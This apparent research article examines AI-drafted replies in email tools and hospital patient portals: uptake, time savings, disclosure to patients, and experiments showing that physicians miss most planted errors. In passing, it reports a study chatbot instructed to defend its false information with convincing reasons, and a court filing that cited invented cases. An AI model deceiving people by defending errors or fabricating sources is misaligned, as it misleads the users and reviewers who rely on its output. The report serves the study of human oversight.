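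Better records would help show whether the user read a draft before sending it. The simplest is how long the draft was on screen. If a 150-word reply was visible for two seconds, nobody read it properly. A longer time doesn't prove that the user read it, because she may have left the draft open while doing something else. Scrolling records help only with drafts too long to fit on one screen. A more useful record would show whether she opened the earlier messages or the calendar before sending, as she would have to do to catch a plausible but wrong date, though even this would show only that she looked in the right place.

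An experimenter can measure directly how often people miss errors by planting a known mistake in some drafts and counting how many people send it. With real mail, this would risk sending a false statement to a client, unless the software stopped the message after the user pressed Send. Researchers have instead run an experiment with errors they chose, so they knew what a careful reviewer should have found. A company could use such a test to learn which patterns of time spent and checking go with missed errors, then look for those patterns in ordinary use.

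### Google's 70% and the Copilot experiment

Google's 70% figure for Help Me Write looks higher than Superhuman's figures, but it dates from 2024 or earlier. PhoneArena's *Google introduces voice prompting and polishing for Gmail's Help Me Write feature* (2024) reports it and attributes it to Google. The tool has since gained personalised drafts, which Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced in May.

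Another difference is that Google seems to count people, while Superhuman counts drafts. If seven out of ten users each accept one of their ten drafts and the other three accept none, a count of people gives 70% and a count of drafts gives 7%. Help Me Write's users already want a draft because they have to request one, while Superhuman's figure includes drafts nobody asked for. According to Google's description of the 2024 version of Gmail's tool, users accepted a draft by clicking Insert, which placed the text in the message without sending it.

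A workplace experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot gives stronger evidence, though about time spent rather than checking. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery at each firm decided which workers got Copilot, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

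Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a licence reduced this by 1.3 hours compared with the control group. The 1.3-hour average includes many people who rarely used Copilot, as the typical licence holder used it in only about 40% of weeks. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, the researchers estimated that it saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

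The researchers couldn't get the second figure simply by comparing regular users with everyone else, because people who take to a new tool may differ in other ways. They used the lottery instead, roughly dividing the average effect of a licence by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users. The published figures imply a share of about 36%, since 1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6. This method assumes that a licence saved no time for anyone else. If people who used Copilot one week in three also saved some time, the estimate of 3.6 hours for regular users is too high because it includes those savings.

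The result may also depend on how time was measured. A session began when a worker opened an email and generally lasted until 15 minutes passed without another being opened. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which could lower the total time recorded even if each message took just as long. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reported a smaller saving of half an hour a week on reading email.

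Regular Copilot users replied to about 14 conversations a week, roughly the same as before, and any gain in speed was not statistically significant. Observer reports that, according to Superhuman's own data, customers who adopt its AI features handle 34% more email and save over four hours a week. But those customers chose the features, and people with growing inboxes have the most reason to do so. Copilot access was assigned by lottery, which makes that result more trustworthy on this point, although it concerns an older product that drafted only on request.

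Dillon and colleagues did not observe what anyone wrote, so their data can't show whether people edited or even read the drafts. The data also can't show how much of the saving came from drafting, since Copilot in Outlook also summarised threads and flagged messages that needed a response. Anyone who read summaries instead of threads would have had less information for checking a draft. The experiment gives no evidence that mistakes increased, but it would not have detected an increase.

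### Deciding what to answer

Supporters of proactive drafts give two different reasons for them. Vohra writes that the hardest part of writing is starting and that editing is much faster than writing from scratch. This argument is about composition, so it supports drafts on request almost as well. *The Agentic Mailroom* argues that people with hundreds of messages a day lose more time working out which ones deserve a reply and what the answer should be than they do typing. It concludes that Google and Microsoft spent two years speeding up a step that was already fast.

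The essay supports this with Superhuman's usage figures, but they don't show where anyone's time went. The argument is still plausible for some mail. When the customer's client lost the car hire confirmations, the work was finding two old emails, since there was little to write and no question of whether to help. Confirmations and simple scheduling are similar, and a person who gets dozens of these a day could save a lot of time, but most people don't get that many. A Gmail product manager once told Vohra that the average Gmail user deals with only two significant emails a day, according to Observer.

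The case against proactive drafts is that they settle too much before the user has thought about the message. A draft below the client's request has already settled that the consultant will reply, do so by email and agree to move the meeting. She might have preferred to keep Thursday, or to ring the client because this is the third postponement. She can still do either, but agreeing takes one click, while refusing means writing a new message. Smart Reply's engineers found that their model's best-scoring answers were usually acceptances, so proactive drafts may well tend to accept requests too. *The Agentic Mailroom* describes the user as going from author to editor, and editors usually start from the existing text.

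The essay accepts this for routine mail and reserves authorship for messages that need original thought. With Auto Drafts, however, the software makes the first attempt to tell the two apart. A request to move a meeting looks routine to anyone who doesn't know that the client has been unhappy since the spring.

If deciding what to answer takes most of the effort, a user who properly reconsiders each draft has to do much of that work again. She still saves some effort, since it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to think of one. In the car hire case, she could check the booking numbers against the original emails in less time than it would take to find them and write the reply. To judge the draft reply to the client's request, she has to ask whether she wants to move the meeting at all, and a finished draft makes that question easy to skip.

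Superhuman could test how much the drafts steer people by randomly withholding them from some messages that would normally get one, then comparing how often users accept, decline or don't reply. If people agree to more meetings when a draft is waiting, the draft has influenced the decision as well as the wording. Counting edits wouldn't show this, because a user the draft has nudged into saying yes has no reason to change it.

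## AI-drafted replies to patients

Hospitals that use AI drafts keep many of the records missing from Superhuman's figures on unedited sends. Patients write through a portal, a secure messaging page run by the hospital, and staff answer from inside the electronic health record, the program that also holds test results and prescriptions. The program stores both the draft and the sent reply, and an audit log records when a clinician opened the message, began a reply and sent it. Researchers can therefore count the unused drafts and compare the others with the replies patients received. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 patient messages, each with its draft and sent reply, from about three months of ordinary work at Stanford Health Care.

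### What happens when a patient writes

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest trials of AI drafts in everyday care, which Stanford ran in the summer of 2023. When a message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, to which the system added the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. GPT-4, a stronger model, then wrote a reply. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". These are proactive drafts, because the software writes them before any clinician asks.

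The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, tried a very similar system in 2024, also built into Epic's record software. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), clinicians there had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it.

In one exchange from Groningen, a doctor had to know what a test was for to improve a draft that the patient would have found sensible. The patient had had stomach flu and asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The doctor noticed that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and advised waiting until four weeks after the virus. The doctor also explained what would follow if the value was high.

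### How often clinicians use the drafts

Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks. The average clinician used an AI draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. That average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Clinicians used a mean of 8.6 of the 59.4 drafts available to them, or about one in seven of all drafts. Pharmacists in primary care used 44%, while the group that included primary care physicians used 15%.

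A longer study in New York found similar use. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. NYU Tandon's own account, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, puts the number of patient messages at more than 55,000. The professionals started from the AI draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts, particularly among physicians.

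The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. The 19.4% must be a share of replies, because if it were a share of all messages, nearly every reply would have started from a draft. On that reading, for every 100 messages, staff send 20 replies, start about four of them from the draft, and leave the other 96 drafts unused. As with Superhuman's unsent drafts, the unused ones weren't necessarily bad, since many of the messages may have needed no written answer.

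Over 16 weeks, 100 Dutch clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies. They kept a substantial amount of the draft's wording in 227 of them, or 25%, which is not far from the American figures. The share they started from the draft was much higher, at 58% (529 replies), but Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some clinicians clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it. The clinicians had to complete an online course to get access, so the hospital's least interested staff probably aren't in the data.

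Use varied widely between specialties. Neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft, gastroenterologists 30% and oncologists 21%. All of them got drafts from the same general prompts. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had told the model not to give medical advice. Patients often write for medical advice, so this restriction may explain many of the discarded drafts.

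### Measuring how much of a draft survives

The Dutch researchers compared each draft with the reply the clinician sent, using two scores that count matching words but divide by different totals. ROUGE-1 is designed to measure coverage, the share of a reference text's words that appear in the other text. BLEU-1 is designed to measure precision, the share of a text's words that appear in the reference, and its standard form also penalises texts that are too short. For example, if a 50-word draft contains four of the six words in the reply "Yes, please come in on Monday", two thirds of the reply's words appear in the draft, but only 8% of the draft's words appear in the reply.

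Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used a BLEU-1 score of 0.1 (a word match of about 10%) to separate drafts that clinicians kept from drafts that they effectively discarded. The median ROUGE-1 score was 0.86 above that threshold, which they interpret as clinicians using 86% of the draft, and 0.16 for replies started from scratch. Replies below the threshold had a median BLEU-1 of only 0.01 but a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58. Short replies made of common words can't fully explain this gap, since the median reply in that group was 37 words long, compared with 50 for the drafts. The scores are therefore safer to use for comparing groups than as literal percentages.

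Like Superhuman's edit rate, neither score measures whether an edit mattered. If a doctor changes "three weeks" to "four weeks" in a 50-word draft, the match stays at 98%, but if she rewrites a correct draft in her own words, it may fall close to zero. These studies show that clinicians reject or rewrite most drafts, but they can't show how often clinicians miss errors. Other researchers measured that by planting errors.

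### Faster replies and more reading

Garcia and colleagues measured read time, from the clinician's last opening of the message to the click that began a reply, and write time, from that click to sending. Neither changed significantly between the five weeks before the pilot and the pilot itself. The average clinician took about 12 seconds longer per reply, up from 260 seconds, which could easily be chance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied 122 physicians in San Diego. Their read time went up, their reply time didn't change, and their replies became longer.

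The Dutch figures show how time spent reading can offset the time saved on writing. They are medians, so the times for the two stages don't add up exactly to the total.

| How the reply began | Replies | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

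Clinicians who kept much of the AI draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who began with a blank reply, but 19 seconds longer before they started writing. The four-second difference in total time wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians who opened the draft but discarded most of it had the highest median total time.

Only the New York study found faster replies. Replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for those written from scratch. However, the clinicians chose when to use a draft, and if they did so mainly for simple questions, those replies would have been quicker anyway.

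Mandal and colleagues also estimated that a clinician who reviews a draft spends about 135% more time reading than one who reads only the patient's message, as reported in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The researchers qualify this estimate because they couldn't be sure whether clinicians had read the drafts they didn't use.

Low use, faster replies and more reading can all be true because they concern different messages. If the 24-second saving is real, then across the 100 New York messages, the four replies that began from a draft save 96 seconds in total. If a patient's message takes 30 seconds to read, reviewing a draft adds about 41 seconds. Reviewing three drafts without using them would therefore take about 123 seconds, more than the four used drafts saved, and 96 drafts went unused. A clinician who ignores most drafts without reading them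 would still save time overall. The net effect depends on how much unused text clinicians read, which the logs don't record.

This is a reason to write fewer drafts, and Mandal and colleagues recommend drafting only for messages where clinicians are likely to want a draft. The system would have to predict which messages those are and would sometimes be wrong. But a missing draft is only a minor inconvenience for a clinician, since she can write the reply as she did before.

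Although the drafts saved no time, the Stanford clinicians reported feeling better. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and exhaustion from work fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. One clinician said the drafts helped translate medical knowledge into language for patients, but another complained of having to read the draft before starting on the actual request.

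The drafts probably don't account for the whole improvement. The average clinician in the pilot used fewer than nine of them in five weeks, which seems too few to change how a job feels. The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have answered more positively because the tool was new or because they knew they were being studied. Still, the pattern is common. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025 and reports low use in live pilots, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

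Stanford and Groningen used GPT-4, and newer models may write drafts that need less work. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) had clinicians rate replies to 51 messages. The clinicians expected to edit replies from two hospital-run models less than replies from Epic's drafting tool. The advantage was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness, and the clinicians still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations. The messages were a selected set and the clinicians weren't answering real patients, so the result may not carry over to a busy clinic.

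### Does editing take longer than writing?

A Dartmouth study received seemingly contradictory coverage in July 2026. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reported that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages* also reported that editing may take longer than writing, but added that the best models cut the expected editing by 25% to 26%. Dartmouth's own release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, includes both claims.

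*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses past conversations between patients and clinicians because the researchers' hospital network doesn't allow their models to be used on live messages. They took 146,000 conversations, used 144,000 for training, and built their tests from the rest. Models wrote drafts for the test messages. The study didn't observe anyone editing these drafts, so another model estimated from the text how much a clinician would have to change.

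The estimate starts with a reply written by a clinician, which serves as the target. The judging model takes each sentence of that reply and looks for the same content in the draft, even if the wording differs. Let *M* be the number of matches, *A* the number of sentences the clinician would have to add, and *D* the number she would have to delete. Then

precision = M / (M + D)

recall = M / (M + A)

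score = 2M / (2M + A + D)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and one matches (M = 1). The clinician then has to add three sentences (A = 3) and delete seven (D = 7), and the score is 2/12, or about 0.17. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 17% reduction in editing, assuming that adding a sentence takes as much work as deleting one.

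But a clinician who starts with a blank reply in this example would write four sentences and delete nothing. With the draft, she reads eight sentences, deletes seven and writes three, so the draft saves time only if the reading and deleting take less time than writing one sentence. The score can therefore be positive even when the draft wastes her time.

The 25% to 26% figure applies to two of the models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 when its prompt listed the themes that good replies contain, such as empathy, follow-up questions and a plan in case symptoms get worse. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had tuned for the task, scored 0.25. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored 0.25 with a plain prompt, but adding the list of themes lowered its score to 0.22. OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 0.05 with a plain prompt.

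The researchers didn't send real patient data to the commercial models, so they scored those models on 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real messages, they tested only small models running on their own server and scored the drafts against the replies clinicians had sent. Average scores on the real messages ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, depending on how the researchers had adapted the models. The researchers suspect that real replies are harder to match because clinicians write them under time pressure and use knowledge scattered across the record.

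In the paper, the 26% cut came from Gemini with the list of general themes, which wasn't fitted to any one physician. Dartmouth's release instead attributes the cut to adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate. The release also says the researchers applied TADPOLE, their tuning method, to six commercial models, but the paper reports it only for three small models.

No measurement supports the claim that editing takes longer. The release leaves editing time to future work, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) notes that the study didn't report it. The nearest support comes from Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, who judges that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message might be quicker writing it from scratch. A cut of about 25% leaves roughly 75% of the editing, so the two headlines may well be optimistic and pessimistic readings of the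 same number. Burdick also says that doctors he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The Dutch table is better evidence because it records real work, and it suggests that a bad draft adds seconds rather than minutes.

A good draft can get a low score. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, then scored each one's replies as if they were drafts for the others. The average was 0.24, about the same as the best models scored. Two clinicians' replies could differ so much that turning one into the other would have taken heavy editing. When a patient with allergies asked for something stronger, one clinician asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked six questions, including about fever and shortness of breath, and told the patient to make an appointment.

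The drafts' omissions are more worrying. In an example from the release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested a change of diet, while a physician asked if she might be pregnant. With a plain prompt, the small models asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* reports a similar weakness in a different set of AI replies. Reviewers noted limitations in gathering information in 37% of 139 replies to general messages, and strengths in 30%.

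The 36% is a demanding standard, though, because it combines real replies with ones that paid clinicians wrote for the study, with ample time and a separate box for each theme. Only 5% of the replies clinicians had actually sent to patients asked about symptoms, so a model that rarely asks questions is closer to ordinary practice than to ideal practice. A hurried clinician reviewing a draft may not notice a missing question, both because she wouldn't have asked it herself and because the draft contains no wrong sentence to draw her attention.

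### Telling patients that AI helped

At Groningen, the ethics committee waived written consent for the study because the hospital informs patients when it uses AI. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such notices put patients off. They ran the test in late 2023 with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system.

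The participants read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. A physician or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply, and physicians checked the AI's replies for accuracy. Each reply carried a notice naming a human or AI as its author, or no notice. The researchers assigned the notices independently of who wrote the reply, so some people read a physician's reply labelled as AI and others the reverse.

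Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies on a five-point satisfaction scale. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and Cavalier and colleagues think they probably also seemed more empathetic. But a notice naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with one naming a human, and by 0.09 compared with no notice. The drop did not vary detectably with who had written the reply or how serious the topic was. If the two effects add up, an AI reply labelled as such would still score about 0.17 points above a physician's reply labelled as human.

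Most participants in all three groups were satisfied, including 78% of those told that AI wrote the message, 82% of those told that a human did, and 81% of those told nothing. Disclosing AI use therefore seems to reduce satisfaction only slightly, at least with this audience. Respondents were older and better educated than those who didn't respond, and none was waiting for their own scan result.

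Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied. They cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who doubts that a bare notice tells patients much and fears that a full technical explanation would overwhelm them. A hospital could let each patient choose whether to be told, but the researchers expect this to be difficult in practice.

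It is also unclear which replies should carry a notice. If the Groningen hospital labelled every reply that began as an AI draft, 302 of the 529 labelled messages would contain little of the AI's text. If it labelled only replies sent unedited, patients wouldn't learn that AI had drafted a reply in which the doctor changed one word. Participants in the Duke study ranked five possible notices, and the most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That fairly describes the norovirus reply, which the doctor largely rewrote, but it would be inaccurate on a draft sent unchanged, because the software wrote the message.

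## Do reviewers catch factual errors? An experiment with planted mistakes

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues planted errors in some AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed the drafts and, on average, missed about two thirds of the faulty ones.

### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

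The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each reviewed 18 drafts, edited them and "sent" the results. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describe:

- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
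- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One answered a message about a sick child with general advice on stomach viruses. The symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment.

The first two are mistakes in the text, which a reader can check against a list of medicines or the current guidance. The fourth draft failed to raise the possibility of ketoacidosis, so a physician could have found every sentence in it reasonable. The blood clot draft falls somewhere between these two kinds of error.

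The researchers counted an error as caught if the physician's edits removed it before she sent the message, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A physician who improved the greeting but left the old vaccination advice in place had missed the error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address each error, a miss rate of 65% to 75%. Only one physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty message.

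For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) changed nothing. The others who missed the error, four to eight per draft, edited the message but left the error in, so counting edits would have misclassified them as careful reviewers.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Only one of the 20 physicians had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had just sent a faulty one. Their view was reasonable, because most of the drafts were fine and they had no way of knowing what they had missed.

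People's accounts of their own checking also can't show how many errors they missed. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Many said they check what AI gives them, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

### What twenty physicians can and can't show

With a sample this small, if 13 of 20 people miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82% because of sampling error alone. The researchers also chose the four errors, and a different four might have been easier to spot.

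The simulation could have biased the result either way. The physicians may have read faster than they would at work because no patient would come to harm, or more carefully because researchers were going to analyse their edits. A doctor answering her own patient also knows things that aren't in a simulated message, just as the consultant may remember that her client never works on Tuesdays.

A larger gap is that no group of physicians answered the messages without drafts. A physician writing without a draft wouldn't have copied its typing error, but she might still have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The experiment measures how often physicians fail to remove an error already in a draft, but it can't show whether they send more errors with drafts than without them.

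### Why reviewers miss errors

Biro and Ratwani take their explanations from earlier research on how people work with machines. One is automation bias, which they think is more common among overworked people. Another is confirmation bias, which would make physicians less critical of a draft that matches their expectations. They also mention functional fixedness, by which they mean that people given an expected diagnosis find it harder to think of less likely ones. The experiment didn't vary any of these factors, so it can't show which of them contributed to the missed errors. To test for automation bias, the researchers could have told half the physicians that a colleague had written the drafts. If those physicians had missed just as many errors, the problem would be reviewing in general rather than trust in machines.

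Experiments that compare the effects of right and wrong advice provide better evidence of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the mammograms, so they had the information they needed to reject a wrong suggestion.

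Another experiment partly makes up for the missing comparison group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy below the baseline without AI advice.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians could choose whether to consult an AI model's suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians whose suggestions were error-free scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%.

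*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers judging matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. Biro's participants were experts doing a familiar task and still missed most of the errors, but no real patient was at stake.

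Two other explanations are popular but less well tested. One is that people assume fluent text is correct. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Researchers could test it by putting the same wrong date in a polished draft and a clumsy one, then comparing how often reviewers miss it.

Omissions may also be harder to see than false statements. Biro's results support this only weakly. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis omission. The average miss rate across all four drafts was about two thirds, so roughly 13 physicians missed each of the other errors on average. A difference of two people could easily be chance.

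Omissions may matter more because they are common. Biro and Ratwani describe a separate test in which physicians read out 11 scripts of real conversations while two programs listened and wrote consultation notes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, spread across 31 of them, and the most common kind was leaving out something that had been discussed. The same problem exists in ordinary email. If a client asks to move Thursday's meeting and requests a copy of the contract, a draft that deals only with the meeting will still read well.

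The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

### How a draft changes the reviewer's own answer

An earlier experiment found that drafts also influence what physicians decide to tell patients. In 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues worked with six radiation oncologists in Boston (*The effect of using a large language model*, 2024). GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios in which cancer patients asked about symptoms, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 drafted a reply to each. The six physicians each answered 26 messages by hand, then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same messages until they were acceptable to send.

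The physicians also judged what would happen if a draft were sent unedited. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was, and few were wrong about the biology. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in Biro's experiment also got the urgency wrong. These figures describe a 2023 model and can't be applied to current ones.

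The replies that the physicians wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The edited versions were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the same physicians' own replies. The drafts contained more education and advice on self-care than the physicians' own replies, and were less likely to tell the patient to come in for an examination.

The physicians also agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.10 for manually written replies to 0.52 for edited ones. Chen and colleagues say this may be a benefit, since consistent advice is often desirable, but that it may also mean physicians adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own.

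The physicians may have left the drafts mostly alone without changing their own minds. Their task was to make each draft acceptable, and a draft can be acceptable without being what they would have written. But patients receive the resulting message, so if the draft leaves out "come in today" and the physician doesn't add it, the patient gets different advice from what the physician would have given. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Danielle Bitterman, the study's senior author, called keeping a human in the loop essential but not a complete solution.

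### Errors in other kinds of text

Few experiments have measured missed errors in business mail. The closest is *Content-Driven Local Response*, in which people answered emails on a phone. The tasks set conditions for the reply, such as being unavailable on a certain day or not selling below a certain price. People who had AI features followed the instructions less closely. The researchers suggest that participants may have monitored the result less or traded some quality for speed. A poor email had no consequences for them, which probably made speed more attractive.

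*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on what people do when they miss errors in everyday writing other than email. The 77 participants worked with a chatbot that gave them false information. In one task, they summarised a 700-word article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts. In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot could offer 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and counted the errors left in the final text.

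In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People who kept few errors pasted less and often edited the text afterwards. In both tasks, careful users tended to read the task page before using the chatbot, and several said they already had an outline in mind. These are correlations, and careful people may simply be more likely both to work this way and to catch errors. Still, an inbox agent makes the careless pattern normal, because the whole reply is already in place.

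In a third task, some participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot but still accepted its answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors with convincing reasons. Opening the calendar is therefore a more reliable way to confirm that Tuesday is free than asking the agent.

Professionals have also missed errors in work with real consequences. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that a higher court later threw out. Cases like this show that expert review can fail, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers catch.

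### Tests of remedies

Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines, so that doctors know to verify them. This might have helped with the typing error, but it would not have helped the child with ketoacidosis, because the problem there was a sentence missing from the draft.

Highlighting can also make people too trusting. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that highlights the facts in a question that support an AI's answer. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. With highlights, they decided about 15 seconds faster but were also more likely to believe an answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

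Explanations also have mixed effects. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. In an email draft, linking "Tuesday at ten" to that day in the calendar makes the time easy to check, while a paragraph on why Tuesday suits everyone adds fluent text that the consultant may believe without checking.

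*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a more elaborate display that showed people checking an agent's work what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

A second AI model can check the first one's draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a Stanford study, tested a checker that looked at up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them. A physician labelled 102 errors in 100 drafts. The checker found 59 of them (58%), compared with 30 when it didn't have the past replies, but it also raised 75 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings were wrong. The researchers compared labels and didn't test whether clinicians who saw the warnings would correct more errors. The warnings might also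 make clinicians less careful with the rest of the draft, since one known form of automation bias is missing problems that a warning system didn't flag.

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had been trained in AI. The physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

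The trial, which is still a preprint, can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It also tested diagnosis rather than letters. The traffic light's reliability depends on the models behind it. For example, three models without access to the consultant's second calendar would all give Tuesday at ten a green light.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance, while Liu and colleagues warn that it adds mental effort and can make people reject good advice. Proactive drafts show the AI's answer first. A mail program could instead hide the draft until the consultant had typed two or three words, such as "yes, Wednesday", and then show whether the draft agreed. She would save less time, but she would make the decision herself.

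### How many faulty messages go out

A miss rate becomes easier to judge as a number of messages. If *N* is the number of drafts a person reviews and sends in a day, *e* the share that are faulty, and *m* the miss rate, then

faulty messages sent = N × e × m

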